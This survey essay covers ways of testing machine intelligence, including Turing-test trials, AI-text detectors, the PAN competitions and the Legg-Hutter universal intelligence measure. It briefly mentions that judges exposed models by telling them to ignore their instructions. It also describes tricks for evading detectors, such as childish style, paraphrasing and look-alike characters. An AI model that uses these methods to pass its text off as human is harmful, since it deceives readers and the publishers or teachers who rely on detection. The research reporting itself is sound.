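In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) dealt with this problem by having each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. The judge knew that exactly one was human and had to say which, so judges could not call everyone human. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the person the judge talked to. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

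The trials tested two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, with two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona version also told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The trials included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, to check that the judges could recognize a weak imitator. The table shows how often judges chose each machine as the human.

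| System and instructions | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
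| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

The judges correctly identified ELIZA as a machine in 77% of the five-minute games, so they were not just guessing. But this check rules out only very poor judges, because someone who can spot a chatbot from the 1960s may still be bad at spotting a modern one.

The persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. A sceptic could credit the people who wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without being told. Their answer is fair if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person. But the minimal instructions already stated the goal, and the models did not work out how to reach it. Bergen similarly says in Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) that the models can appear human but may be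 less able to work out what that takes. Working out how to reach a goal is part of what most people mean by general intelligence.

GPT-4.5's 73% also differs from the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. Reversing the judges' choices would have given the right answer in 73% of those games, so the conversations contained clues to which player was the machine, but the judges tended to read them the wrong way round. They received no feedback after each round and so had little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since used the transcripts to test machine judges.

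Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, and suggest that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

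### Longer conversations

The typical five-minute conversation contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another trial with 205 online workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes. The typical conversation then had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges chose it as the human in 59% of games, and they still did no better than chance against Llama 3.1.

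The extra time may have helped a little, but the difference could easily be chance. Against Llama 3.1 with the same persona, online workers were right in 35% of the five-minute games and 44% of the 15-minute games, with about 150 games in each group. Even 44% is worse than guessing. Within the longer trial, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found no significant effect of length when people had to tell real online group discussions from generated ones, although they could only read the discussions, not ask questions.

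Even a 15-minute conversation leaves much of what people expect from AGI untested. For example, a judge who talks to GPT-5 only once can't discover that it lacks long-term memory. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding.

### The ELIZA effect and the cues judges use

People tend to attribute human qualities to simple programs, which is known as the ELIZA effect after the chatbot. Critics of the Turing test often cite it to argue that people are poor judges of intelligence. The trials partly support this argument, because judges chose ELIZA as the human about as often as they chose GPT-4o, a far more capable system.

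But many judges took ELIZA for a person because it did not behave like the polite, well-informed modern assistant they expected an AI to be. One wrote that it was sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. These explanations suggest that the judges were not simply seeing a mind in everything.

Judges rarely asked the kind of questions Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by the style of the writing, such as a typing error, or by how smoothly the conversation went, and some said they could "just tell".

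Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily write about an experience like being in love because they were trained on so much text about it. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. But few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges in other ways. The students were more accurate than the online workers with almost every kind of question. They could also ask about campus life, which they shared with the human player, but most of them still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student.

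One of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something. This is awkward for a test of intelligence, because a machine can lose by showing that it knows too much. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how human a machine seems, which is only one kind of evidence about intelligence. They defend the test against the charge that models pass it with simple tricks, since a machine has to seem more human than the real person in at least half of its games. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of humanlikeness, but passing does not show that a machine can do the many other things people can do, because most judges never asked it to.

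### How many judgements a trial needs

To say that a machine passes because judges do no better than chance, researchers need enough games to detect judges who do slightly better. Over 20 games, a judge who is right 55% of the time gets 11 correct answers on average, compared with 10 for someone who guesses, and luck easily produces a larger difference.

Researchers usually choose a sample size by fixing two risks. With a significance level of 5%, a trial will mistake pure guessing for something else 5% of the time. With a power of 80%, it will detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of judgements needed is

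n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.5)]² ≈ 780.

At five minutes a game, one judge would need 65 hours. Better judges would need far fewer games, about 195 if they are right 60% of the time and about 29 if they are right 75% of the time.

In the table, the students were right in 59 of 108 games (55%) against Llama 3.1 with a persona. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the result does not differ significantly from chance. But if students really are right 55% of the time, a trial with 108 games has less than a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. The result is therefore compatible both with guessing and with a modest ability to spot the machine. GPT-4.5's pass does not have this weakness, because judges in both groups chose it as the human well over half the time.

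An average can also hide a few very good judges. If one judge in ten is always right and the other nine guess, the group will be right 55% of the time. Each person judged only four games in the five-minute trials, which is too few to identify such judges. If 284 people guessed, about 18 would get all four right by luck.

### Finding better judges

Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, but they asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither consistently predicted accuracy. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, tested 46 master's students with a background in cognitive or computer science and found that in some conditions they did no better than chance at telling AI-generated pictures from human art. This is weak evidence about conversation because the students could not question the pictures, and the AI-generated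 ones came from a selection that OpenAI had published.

*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a proposal to look for skilled judges directly. Researchers would first find out who is best at telling people from machines, then test new machines against those judges. The second stage would need new games, because some people who did well in the first stage would only have been lucky. If a machine fooled judges with a proven record, bad judging would be a much less likely explanation.

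Turing might not have wanted such judges, since he said in a 1952 radio discussion that judges should not be experts on machines. His preference makes sense if the aim is to learn how ordinary people respond to a machine, and some philosophers think this response is part of what intelligence is.

### Intelligence as a response

People who complain that humans are bad judges assume that whether a machine is intelligent doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Proudfoot's reading of Turing challenges this assumption, and Michael Wheeler, another philosopher, has developed the idea that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. For example, a joke is funny if it tends to amuse suitable people in suitable conditions, and it would be strange to call a joke hilarious if nobody could ever find it funny.

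Proudfoot uses this idea to explain why Turing included a judge. According to Pantsar, she argues that Turing could have given the machine a series of tasks if he had cared only about its behaviour. The outcome of the game depends instead on how the interrogator responds.

This view offers an answer to the ELIZA effect. A single judge can still be wrong, but if suitable judges in suitable conditions all respond to a machine as intelligent, then on this view they have not missed any further fact. It is difficult, however, to decide who is suitable. Students chose Llama 3.1 as the human in 45% of games and online workers in 65%, and it would be odd to conclude that the model was more intelligent when it talked to online workers. Those judges were also deciding whether it was human, which is a different question from whether it was intelligent.

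The view also works better for the word "intelligent" than for particular abilities. Whether a machine can find its way round a building or remember last week's conversation does not depend on how anyone responds to it. So if a definition of AGI lists such abilities, whether a machine meets it depends little on the judge's response.

### A test inside a community

Pantsar keeps human judges but objects to making deception the goal of the test, because how well a machine pretends to be a person may not show whether it is intelligent. In his community-based intelligence test, researchers introduce an AI system to an online group, such as a community of mathematicians, without telling the members. The system writes proofs and discusses them as any other member would, perhaps for a couple of years. The researchers then reveal that one of the newcomers was a machine and ask the members which one.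 If the system was the only newcomer, the researchers could ask members to rate one another's intelligence and see whether the machine is rated lower.

This answers several objections to the Turing test. A machine is less likely to succeed through lucky small talk over two years of shared work than in five minutes of chat. The members do not suspect anyone of being a machine, whereas judges in a Turing test often mistake people for machines because they are looking for one. The developers would also be training the system to do mathematics rather than to imitate human typing errors.

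Pantsar's test still requires researchers to conceal what the system is, probably behind a false name and email address, and the community's members cannot consent beforehand. Members who are not looking for a machine may also pay too little attention to notice one. Pantsar replies that communities have their own reasons to weed out incompetent members, which is more convincing for mathematicians checking proofs than for a casual discussion forum. He also says that the machine would be free to outperform the humans, but one that produced a good proof every hour would soon make people suspicious. Pantsar had no plans to run the test, and a pass would show intelligence in one field, not AGI.

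### Days of work instead of minutes of chat

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of work for either a machine or a skilled professional. The test-taker gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including a web browser and a video-calling program. The judge might train the test-taker as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls with ongoing feedback. The machine does not have to pretend to be human, and it passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

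Ng's main objection to the original Turing test is that it rewards fooling the judges rather than intelligence. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the test, programs fooled judges by imitating human typing errors, which helped them perhaps more than intelligence did. In Ng's version, typing errors would count only as mistakes. Several days of training and feedback would also show whether a system can learn a job and remember what it has learned, which a short chat cannot show.

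Ng keeps the judge's freedom to choose the tasks, so developers cannot tune a model to them in advance, as they can, even unintentionally, with a benchmark that everyone has seen. However, two judges may set tasks of very different difficulty. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) mentions that the Turing test is commonly criticized as difficult to standardize, and Ng's version would be even harder.

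It would also be slow. Suppose each task takes three days, and a judge compares the machine's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. If judges preferred the professional's work 55% of the time, a trial would again need about 780 comparisons to detect the difference reliably. That is 2,340 days of work for the professionals alone. A clear failure would take far fewer comparisons to establish. Ng would welcome that result because he thinks companies have exaggerated how close AGI is.

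Success at a single job cannot show that a machine is generally intelligent either, since a machine that is excellent at answering calls may be useless at bookkeeping. Ng's judges would have to set many kinds of work and know enough about each to recognise when it was done well.

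## The Voight-Kampff test and machines that detect machines

The judges in Jones and Bergen's trials had only the conversation to judge by. In Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the examiner also has an instrument that records how the suspect's body reacts to each question. Dick called this the Voigt-Kampff test, and the film *Blade Runner* (1982) made it famous under the spelling Voight-Kampff.

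### An empathy test for androids

The novel takes place after a nuclear war that has left most animals endangered or extinct. Companies build androids as servants for people who emigrate to other planets, and some androids escape to Earth. They look human, and the newest model, the Nexus-6, is too clever for an intelligence test to expose.

Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter for the San Francisco police, looks for a lack of empathy. He sticks a disc to the suspect's cheek to record blushing and shines a narrow beam of light into one eye to record tension in the eye muscles. Then he describes situations that ought to upset anyone in a society that treasures animals, such as being given a calfskin wallet for a birthday, or a little boy showing his parent his butterfly collection and killing jar. The suspect's answers matter less than the size and speed of these physical reactions, because people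 can't control them.

Deckard must find out whether the test works on the Nexus-6 android. The android's maker, the Rosen Association, has him examine Rachael, supposedly the niece of its head, Eldon Rosen. Her readings indicate that she is an android. Rosen objects that she is human and that the test is wrong about her because she grew up on a spaceship and never learned how people on Earth feel about animals. Deckard almost accepts this. Then he remarks that his briefcase is genuine human babyhide. The needles swing, but a fraction of a second too late, and he concludes that she is an android. Rosen, who had business reasons to discredit the test, admits it.

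His story was plausible because the test has a real weakness. Deckard's boss had already warned him that some psychiatric patients with blunted emotions might fail it, and the police would then kill a human being. The novel does have a ground truth, since a bone marrow analysis also shows who is an android.

In the film, Deckard needs more than a hundred questions to identify Rachael as artificial, compared with the usual twenty or thirty. Her maker does not dispute the result, and Rachael does not know she is artificial.

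The Voight-Kampff test is a poor model for machines that detect machines, because a person is still the judge. Deckard chooses the questions, reads the dials and decides what a late reaction means. The test also doesn't measure intelligence. Nobody in the novel doubts that Rachael is intelligent, and her slow reaction to the briefcase doesn't make her less intelligent. The test relies on physical reactions such as blushing, which a language model doesn't have. Researchers can examine a model's internal states, but most real detectors have only its text.

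### Recognising intelligence as a mark of intelligence

In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine being tested is the judge. It passes if it can tell people from machines in exactly the cases where a human judge can. Watt thought that people attribute minds to others in proportion to how much the others resemble them, and a machine that passed would be judging others much as people do. Walsh (2022) says in *The Meta-Turing Test* that Watt meant the test mainly as a thought experiment.

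Under Watt's rule, a machine that could reliably identify GPT-4.5 as the machine would fail the inverted test, because most human judges in the three-party trials took GPT-4.5 for the human. Like Turing's test, the inverted test therefore measures ability only up to the human level, so nobody could use it to find a judge that is better than people.

It is also easy to cheat. Walsh explains that a program could give everyone a list of pronoun puzzles. One of them states that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big", and asks what is too big. People answered about 92% of such puzzles correctly in one experiment, while the best program in a 2016 competition managed 58%. A judge with a stored list could therefore have told people from programs without understanding the puzzles. Language models have since learned to solve them, but any other task with a similar gap between people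 and machines would work as well.

Nobody checks whether the human judge in Turing's game can recognise intelligence, because people assume that this ability comes with being intelligent. The Reciprocal Turing Test, a proposal from philosophy, starts from this assumption. If it is correct, a machine with human-like intelligence should also be able to recognise intelligence. Similarly, if a cat seems to treat a robot vacuum cleaner as a thinking being, its owner has a reason to think the cat is less intelligent.

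In this test, every pair of participants talks twice, for five minutes each time, and the participants then say who was human. With n participants this takes 5n(n − 1) minutes if only one pair talks at a time, so 24 participants would need 46 hours. The organisers check whether recognition is symmetric (if A accepts B as a thinker, B accepts A) and transitive (if A accepts B and B accepts C, A accepts C). Participants who break these patterns judge differently from the rest of the group. But a group can agree and be wrong, as when people in the past agreed that some other group of people was not fully intelligent.

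Walsh also has people and machines judge each other, but he sets a more definite rule for passing. People must consistently mistake the machine for a human, and the machine must reliably recognise the other machines that people recognise. People would spot a program that recites puzzles, and a chatbot that dodges questions would struggle to recognise other machines. Walsh suggests using at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines, perhaps in 30-minute conversations. He would admit only the best programs, so that a developer couldn't enter several weak ones to make the judging easy.

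In three-player games, a machine meets Walsh's standard for the first part if judges choose it as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 with a persona has already exceeded that rate in five-minute chats, so whether it passed the whole test would depend on the second part. There too, the machine only has to match human judges. Walsh argues that nobody should repeat the test once a machine has passed, because people could then no longer claim to tell humans from machines reliably.

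Hernández-Orallo rejects the idea that being able to tell humans from machines is enough to make something intelligent. He points out that machine-learning programs already estimate people's personality, and even their IQ, from social networks much better than other people can. He sees the success of these narrow statistical programs as a sign that a judge without intelligence might also be good at telling people from machines.

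CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, support his objection. A CAPTCHA is a kind of Turing test in which a program judges each visitor alone, without a human to compare. The program may do no more than check the visitor's clicks against stored answers. Hardly anyone would call it intelligent, even if it never made a mistake, and people who fail a CAPTCHA blame the puzzle. But a CAPTCHA needs a task that is easy for most people and hard for machines, and such tasks become scarcer as machines improve.

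The case for the Reciprocal Turing Test allows for this, because it treats judging as necessary but not sufficient for human-like intelligence. Even the claim that judging is necessary is doubtful, since GPT-4.5 fooled students and nobody would conclude that they lacked human intelligence.

### Language models as judges

In 2024, Jones and colleagues tested how well machines can tell people from machines by giving transcripts of Turing-test conversations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human readers. The models and the readers were both less accurate than the people who had held the conversations, and did worse than chance overall. They judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people. The models are old and could only read the transcripts, so the experiment shows little about what a current model could find out by asking its own questions.

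Newer models have done better on a different kind of text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a competition to tell whether a person or an AI had written the solution to a problem. Condrey asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each solution separately. He used their answer when they agreed and a conventional statistical classifier when they did not. This method came first among nine teams, with an F1 score of 0.85, averaged over the human and machine classes. For the machine class, F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-made with the share of machine-made texts that are flagged. A perfect score is 1.

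However, agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they shared a bias. Both tended to answer "AI" on short solutions with few clues, so they sometimes made the same mistake, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

### How text detectors work

Most detectors score a finished text, usually from 0 for human to 1 for machine, without interviewing its author. Condrey sorts the methods into three families.

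Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model works through it and records the probability it would have given to each word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the text's perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N].

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Machine-written text tends to have a low perplexity because language models favour likely words. But people also write predictable text, such as contracts. A detector called Binoculars is designed to improve on this measure by comparing two models' perplexities.

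Other detectors use stylometry, the measurement of writing style. They calculate features such as average sentence length or the proportion of words that occur only once. They may also measure how much the text can be compressed, since repetitive writing compresses better. The third family consists of language models trained further on texts labelled "human" or "machine", so that they learn the distinguishing features from the examples.

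A clue that reliably identifies machine writing in training can be useless on different texts. In Condrey's competition, all the training texts were about mathematics, while most of the test texts were about other subjects, such as business and finance. The phrase "Final Answer:", characteristic of one model, appeared in 93.6% of the machine-written training examples his table describes, but in none of the test texts. One of his classifiers scored 0.97 on texts he had held back from the training material, but only 0.69 in the competition.

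### The PAN competitions

PAN, a series of workshops on the forensic analysis of text, has run a "Voight-Kampff" competition at CLEF, a European conference, since 2024. In the first year, each detector received one human text and one machine text and had to pick the human one, which was easy for the detectors. Since 2025, they have had to classify a single text as written by a person or a machine, which is harder because they have no second text to compare it with.

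A second group of teams tries to produce texts that escape detection. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results for 24 detectors. The table shows two of these detectors and two standard methods that the organisers ran for comparison. The overall score is the average of five measures, with a maximum of 1.

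| Detector at PAN 2025 | Overall score | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry, a language model with further training | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Standard method based on word frequencies | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Entry in 21st place | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

An overall score can be misleading. The entry in the third row called every text machine-made, so it was useless as a detector, but it still scored 0.870, partly because about 70% of the test texts were machine-made. The organisers had adjusted Binoculars for overall accuracy, so it might have raised fewer false alarms with its original settings. Only eight of the 24 entries beat the simple method based on word frequencies.

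Many detectors were easy to evade. Asking a model to write like a seven-year-old was often enough, and this worked even better against the ten best entries than against the rest. Paraphrasing the text with a program worked better still, but often left it barely readable. The winner missed 42% of the paraphrased texts but was unaffected by the other disguises. Its developer had trained it partly on texts in which similar-looking characters replaced ordinary letters, and had chosen the final version by testing it on texts from other sources.

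Human writers who tried to hide their personal style still came across as human, and the false alarms had other causes. Bevendorff and colleagues single out two human texts that gave many detectors trouble, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and an introduction to language models. The treaty is a real counterpart to the worry in Dick's novel, since humans obviously wrote it but it doesn't sound human.

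According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers of the 2026 competition told the models to imitate a particular human author and promised surprises in the test set, such as unfamiliar models. Condrey, who entered for his company WritersLogic, came seventh with an overall score of 0.887. The same system scored 0.979 on the 2025 texts, which suggests that the new ones were harder, at least for his methods. But the system that came second in 2026 scored 0.974, so some detectors still did well. Another detector that the same team trained on the same texts scored only 0.882. A general claim that AI detectors work or don't work is therefore of little use to someone who has to rely on a particular one.

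Most of this evidence concerns English. *AbjadGenEval* (Ezzini, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports top F1 scores of 0.93 for Arabic and 0.89 for Urdu in a 2026 competition on news articles in languages that use Arabic script.

Human readers vary in accuracy even more than the programs do. Hernández-Orallo mentions that people judging news articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, were right only about 52% of the time, close to guessing. Practice can make a big difference, though. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported in 2025 that the majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles, better than most of the detectors in the same study. The PAN detectors judged different texts, so these figures don't show whether the five readers would have beaten the winner, but some people are clearly good at this task. A program's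 main advantage over them is that it can read millions of texts.

Many documents mix human and machine writing. The second part of PAN's 2025 competition used six categories, including human texts that a machine had polished and machine texts that a person had edited. The best F1 score was 0.65. A detector that labels texts only as "human" or "machine" hides this difficulty, because someone still has to decide how much editing makes a text count as a machine's.

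### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half the texts it flags. Suppose that it catches 95% of machine texts (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of human texts (its specificity). A publisher runs it on 10,000 manuscripts, of which 1%, or 100, are machine-made. The detector flags 95 of those, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 human manuscripts, which is 99. Out of 194 flagged manuscripts, only 95 come from a machine. As a formula, the probability that a flag is right is

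(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

If half the manuscripts were machine-made, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Only the proportion of machine-made manuscripts, which statisticians call the base rate, has changed.

If 1% of texts came from machines, about 62% of the winner's flags would be right at the error rates in the table, compared with about 8% for the method based on word frequencies. Flags look far more reliable in tests where most texts come from machines than they would be for a publisher or teacher who receives few such texts.

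Deckard partly avoids this problem because he examines only suspects. A publisher could likewise treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, for example by asking the writer for earlier drafts. PAN also lets detectors return exactly 0.5 to leave a case undecided, and one of its measures penalizes this less than a wrong answer. Leaving a case undecided is a sensible option for any judge, human or machine, if a false accusation does serious harm.

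### Whether such a test will always exist

*There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, argues that machines will probably keep some detectable peculiarities even as they become more capable. A language model might write blandly, overuse certain phrases or have too little information about things people rarely discuss, such as their private fears. An image model might draw hands badly or make everything a little too pretty.

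Several of his examples are already out of date. Image models have become much better at hands and lettering, and a language model with a search tool can keep up with the news. His general point is stronger than the examples because a detector needs only some difference, and it doesn't matter which one. If a detector sees equal numbers of human and machine texts, the best accuracy it could possibly reach is

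1/2 + d/2,

where d measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. (Take any set of possible texts, and compare the chance that a human text belongs to it with the chance that a machine text does. The largest gap that any set can produce is d.) If d is 0.1, even a perfect detector is right only 55% of the time about a single text. But if it has 101 independent texts from the same source and goes with the majority of its verdicts, it will be right about 84% of the time. A very small difference can therefore be enough to expose a machine that writes a great deal.

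The "always" in Sempere's title is still too strong. Developers can train a model to remove any difference that a detector finds, and nothing guarantees that another will remain in a short text, such as a single page by an unknown writer. Sempere himself says only that it "seems plausible" that ways of identifying machines will remain.

He also mentions watermarks, hidden signals that a developer adds so that others can identify the output later. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, note that many AI companies now use them because detecting machine text by its style has limits. PAN has added a competition in which a program marks a text, the organisers alter the text to try to destroy the mark, and the program then has to find it. A watermark could keep working after a model's style becomes indistinguishable from a person's, but only if the developer cooperates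 and nobody removes it.

Sempere came to this subject while forecasting a question that defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a very capable human with expert help. He realised that such a system might take a very long time to appear, even if AI had already transformed the economy, because a harmless quirk could keep giving the machine away. For example, he had used an image model to improve a picture of himself, and the picture was no less useful to him for any flaws that might have exposed it as artificial.

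Knowing that a machine wrote a text does not tell us how intelligent the machine is, as watermarks show most clearly. If a developer adds a perfect watermark to a model, a detector that could never recognise the model's writing will now recognise it every time, although the model's abilities have not changed. The seven-year-old trick makes a model's writing harder to detect by making it more childish. An assessor who took escape from detection as a sign of intelligence would have to give the childish version the higher mark.

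## Letting machines set the questions

An examiner has to devise tasks, while a detector only sorts finished texts. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter hoped to have a program devise the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they point out that most intelligence tests consist of one-off problems, which show what people already know and can do but not how well they learn. A better test would set a series of problems and give feedback after each attempt. Such tests take an examiner a lot of time and leave more room for the examiner's bias, but Legg and Hutter thought an automatic examiner could overcome both problems.

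### A score over every possible environment

Their definition treats every test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, its best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a guess of two is right in 81% of rounds, and an agent that learns from the tosses will switch to guessing two.

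Universal intelligence, written Υ, adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer can simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, and Σ means that the sum covers all such environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments that pay out at most 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
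- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the reference machine, the computer on which the program has to run.

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32, and a 15-bit environment has a weight of 1/32,768.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. The four numbers fit both rules, and people reject 58 because the rule behind it is more complicated.

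*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. The choice of weights can determine which agent scores higher. It may be sensible for a test-taker to prefer simple explanations, but that doesn't mean success in simple environments should count most. Simple environments also aren't always easier than complex ones. Legg and Hutter note that a very complex environment can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

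### Why nobody can calculate it

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it is an infinite sum and there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. A computer can try all programs in order of length, but some run forever, and it cannot always determine whether a short program that is still running will eventually produce the right result. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can keep getting closer to the true value but cannot determine how close it is.

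The second problem is that somebody has to choose the reference machine, and unlimited computing time would not solve it. Suppose that environment X takes 3 bits to describe on one machine and environment Y takes 10. An agent that gets the full reward in X and nothing in Y earns 1/8 from the pair, while an agent with the opposite results earns 1/1,024. On another machine, X might take 10 bits and Y might take 3, which would reverse the agents' ranking. A theorem limits how much an environment's description length can differ between the two machines, but the limit can be large. A difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

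Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much scores can depend on this choice. Hutter had designed a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible Υ if it uses the same reference machine as the test. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any program, even one that always takes the same action, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

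According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent with the highest score, Υ, makes the best decisions on average under the weights used in the test. The score therefore measures how well an agent suits those weights, which a person had to choose.

### From the formula to a usable test

Hernández-Orallo had already used the same theory to build a test in the late 1990s. In his C-test, the test-taker continues a series of letters such as "abbcccdddde". The next letter is another e, because each letter appears once more than the one before it. A program generates the series, and a variant of Kolmogorov complexity determines how difficult each one is. The correct continuation follows from the shortest explanation of the series. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that this answers an old complaint about such puzzles,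 that the "right" answer is only what the examiner had in mind. But the C-test measures a single ability, and fairly simple programs can do well at it.

They also explain why Υ would make a poor test even if someone could compute it. By their calculation, more than 99% of the weight falls on environments smaller than 8 bits, which is about the space a computer needs to store one typed letter. The formula also doesn't account for an agent's speed or adapt to the agent.

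Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime" test to avoid these problems. It uses a finite sample of environments and a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. It takes speed into account and makes the tasks simpler or more complex to suit the test-taker. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. In principle, the same test would work for a person, an ape or a program.

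In the environments for such a test, random actions must earn nothing on average, so that a positive score is better than chance. The test-taker must also never get stuck where the rewards stay good or bad whatever it does, because its later score would then not reflect its ability.

### People against a simple algorithm

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The simplified test did not adapt to the test-taker or measure speed.

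Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells in repeating patterns, with Good leaving rewards and Evil leaving penalties. The test-taker had to work out which was which and choose its moves accordingly. The screen for people showed Good and Evil as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given them an unfair hint. The test took 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes for a person.

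People scored 0.237 and Q-learning scored 0.259 on a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves average 0. The difference was not statistically significant. The trial was small, but the published statistics imply that the true difference was probably between 0.09 in favour of Q-learning and 0.05 in favour of people, so a large human advantage is unlikely. Both did worse in more complex environments, so the measure of complexity at least partly reflected difficulty.

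Taken at face value, the result puts Q-learning, a simple algorithm, level with university researchers. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded instead that the test was probably not general enough. Some details had helped Q-learning; for example, they had tried 400 combinations of settings for it beforehand and chosen one that worked well in this kind of environment. But they mainly suspected the way they had selected the environments. A random selection that favours simple environments offers little chance to deal with other intelligent beings or build on earlier knowledge, so people could make little use of the abilities that set them apart.

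The researchers checked the test against their own judgement, and could reject the result only because they already knew that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If they had compared two unfamiliar systems, neither obviously more capable, they would have had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Someone using an automatic test to decide whether a new system is AGI could easily be in that position.

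### Programs that test one another

Adding other intelligent agents can make the environments richer. A random program is very unlikely to be intelligent, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a recursive Turing test, in which programs that do well become the opponents in later rounds.

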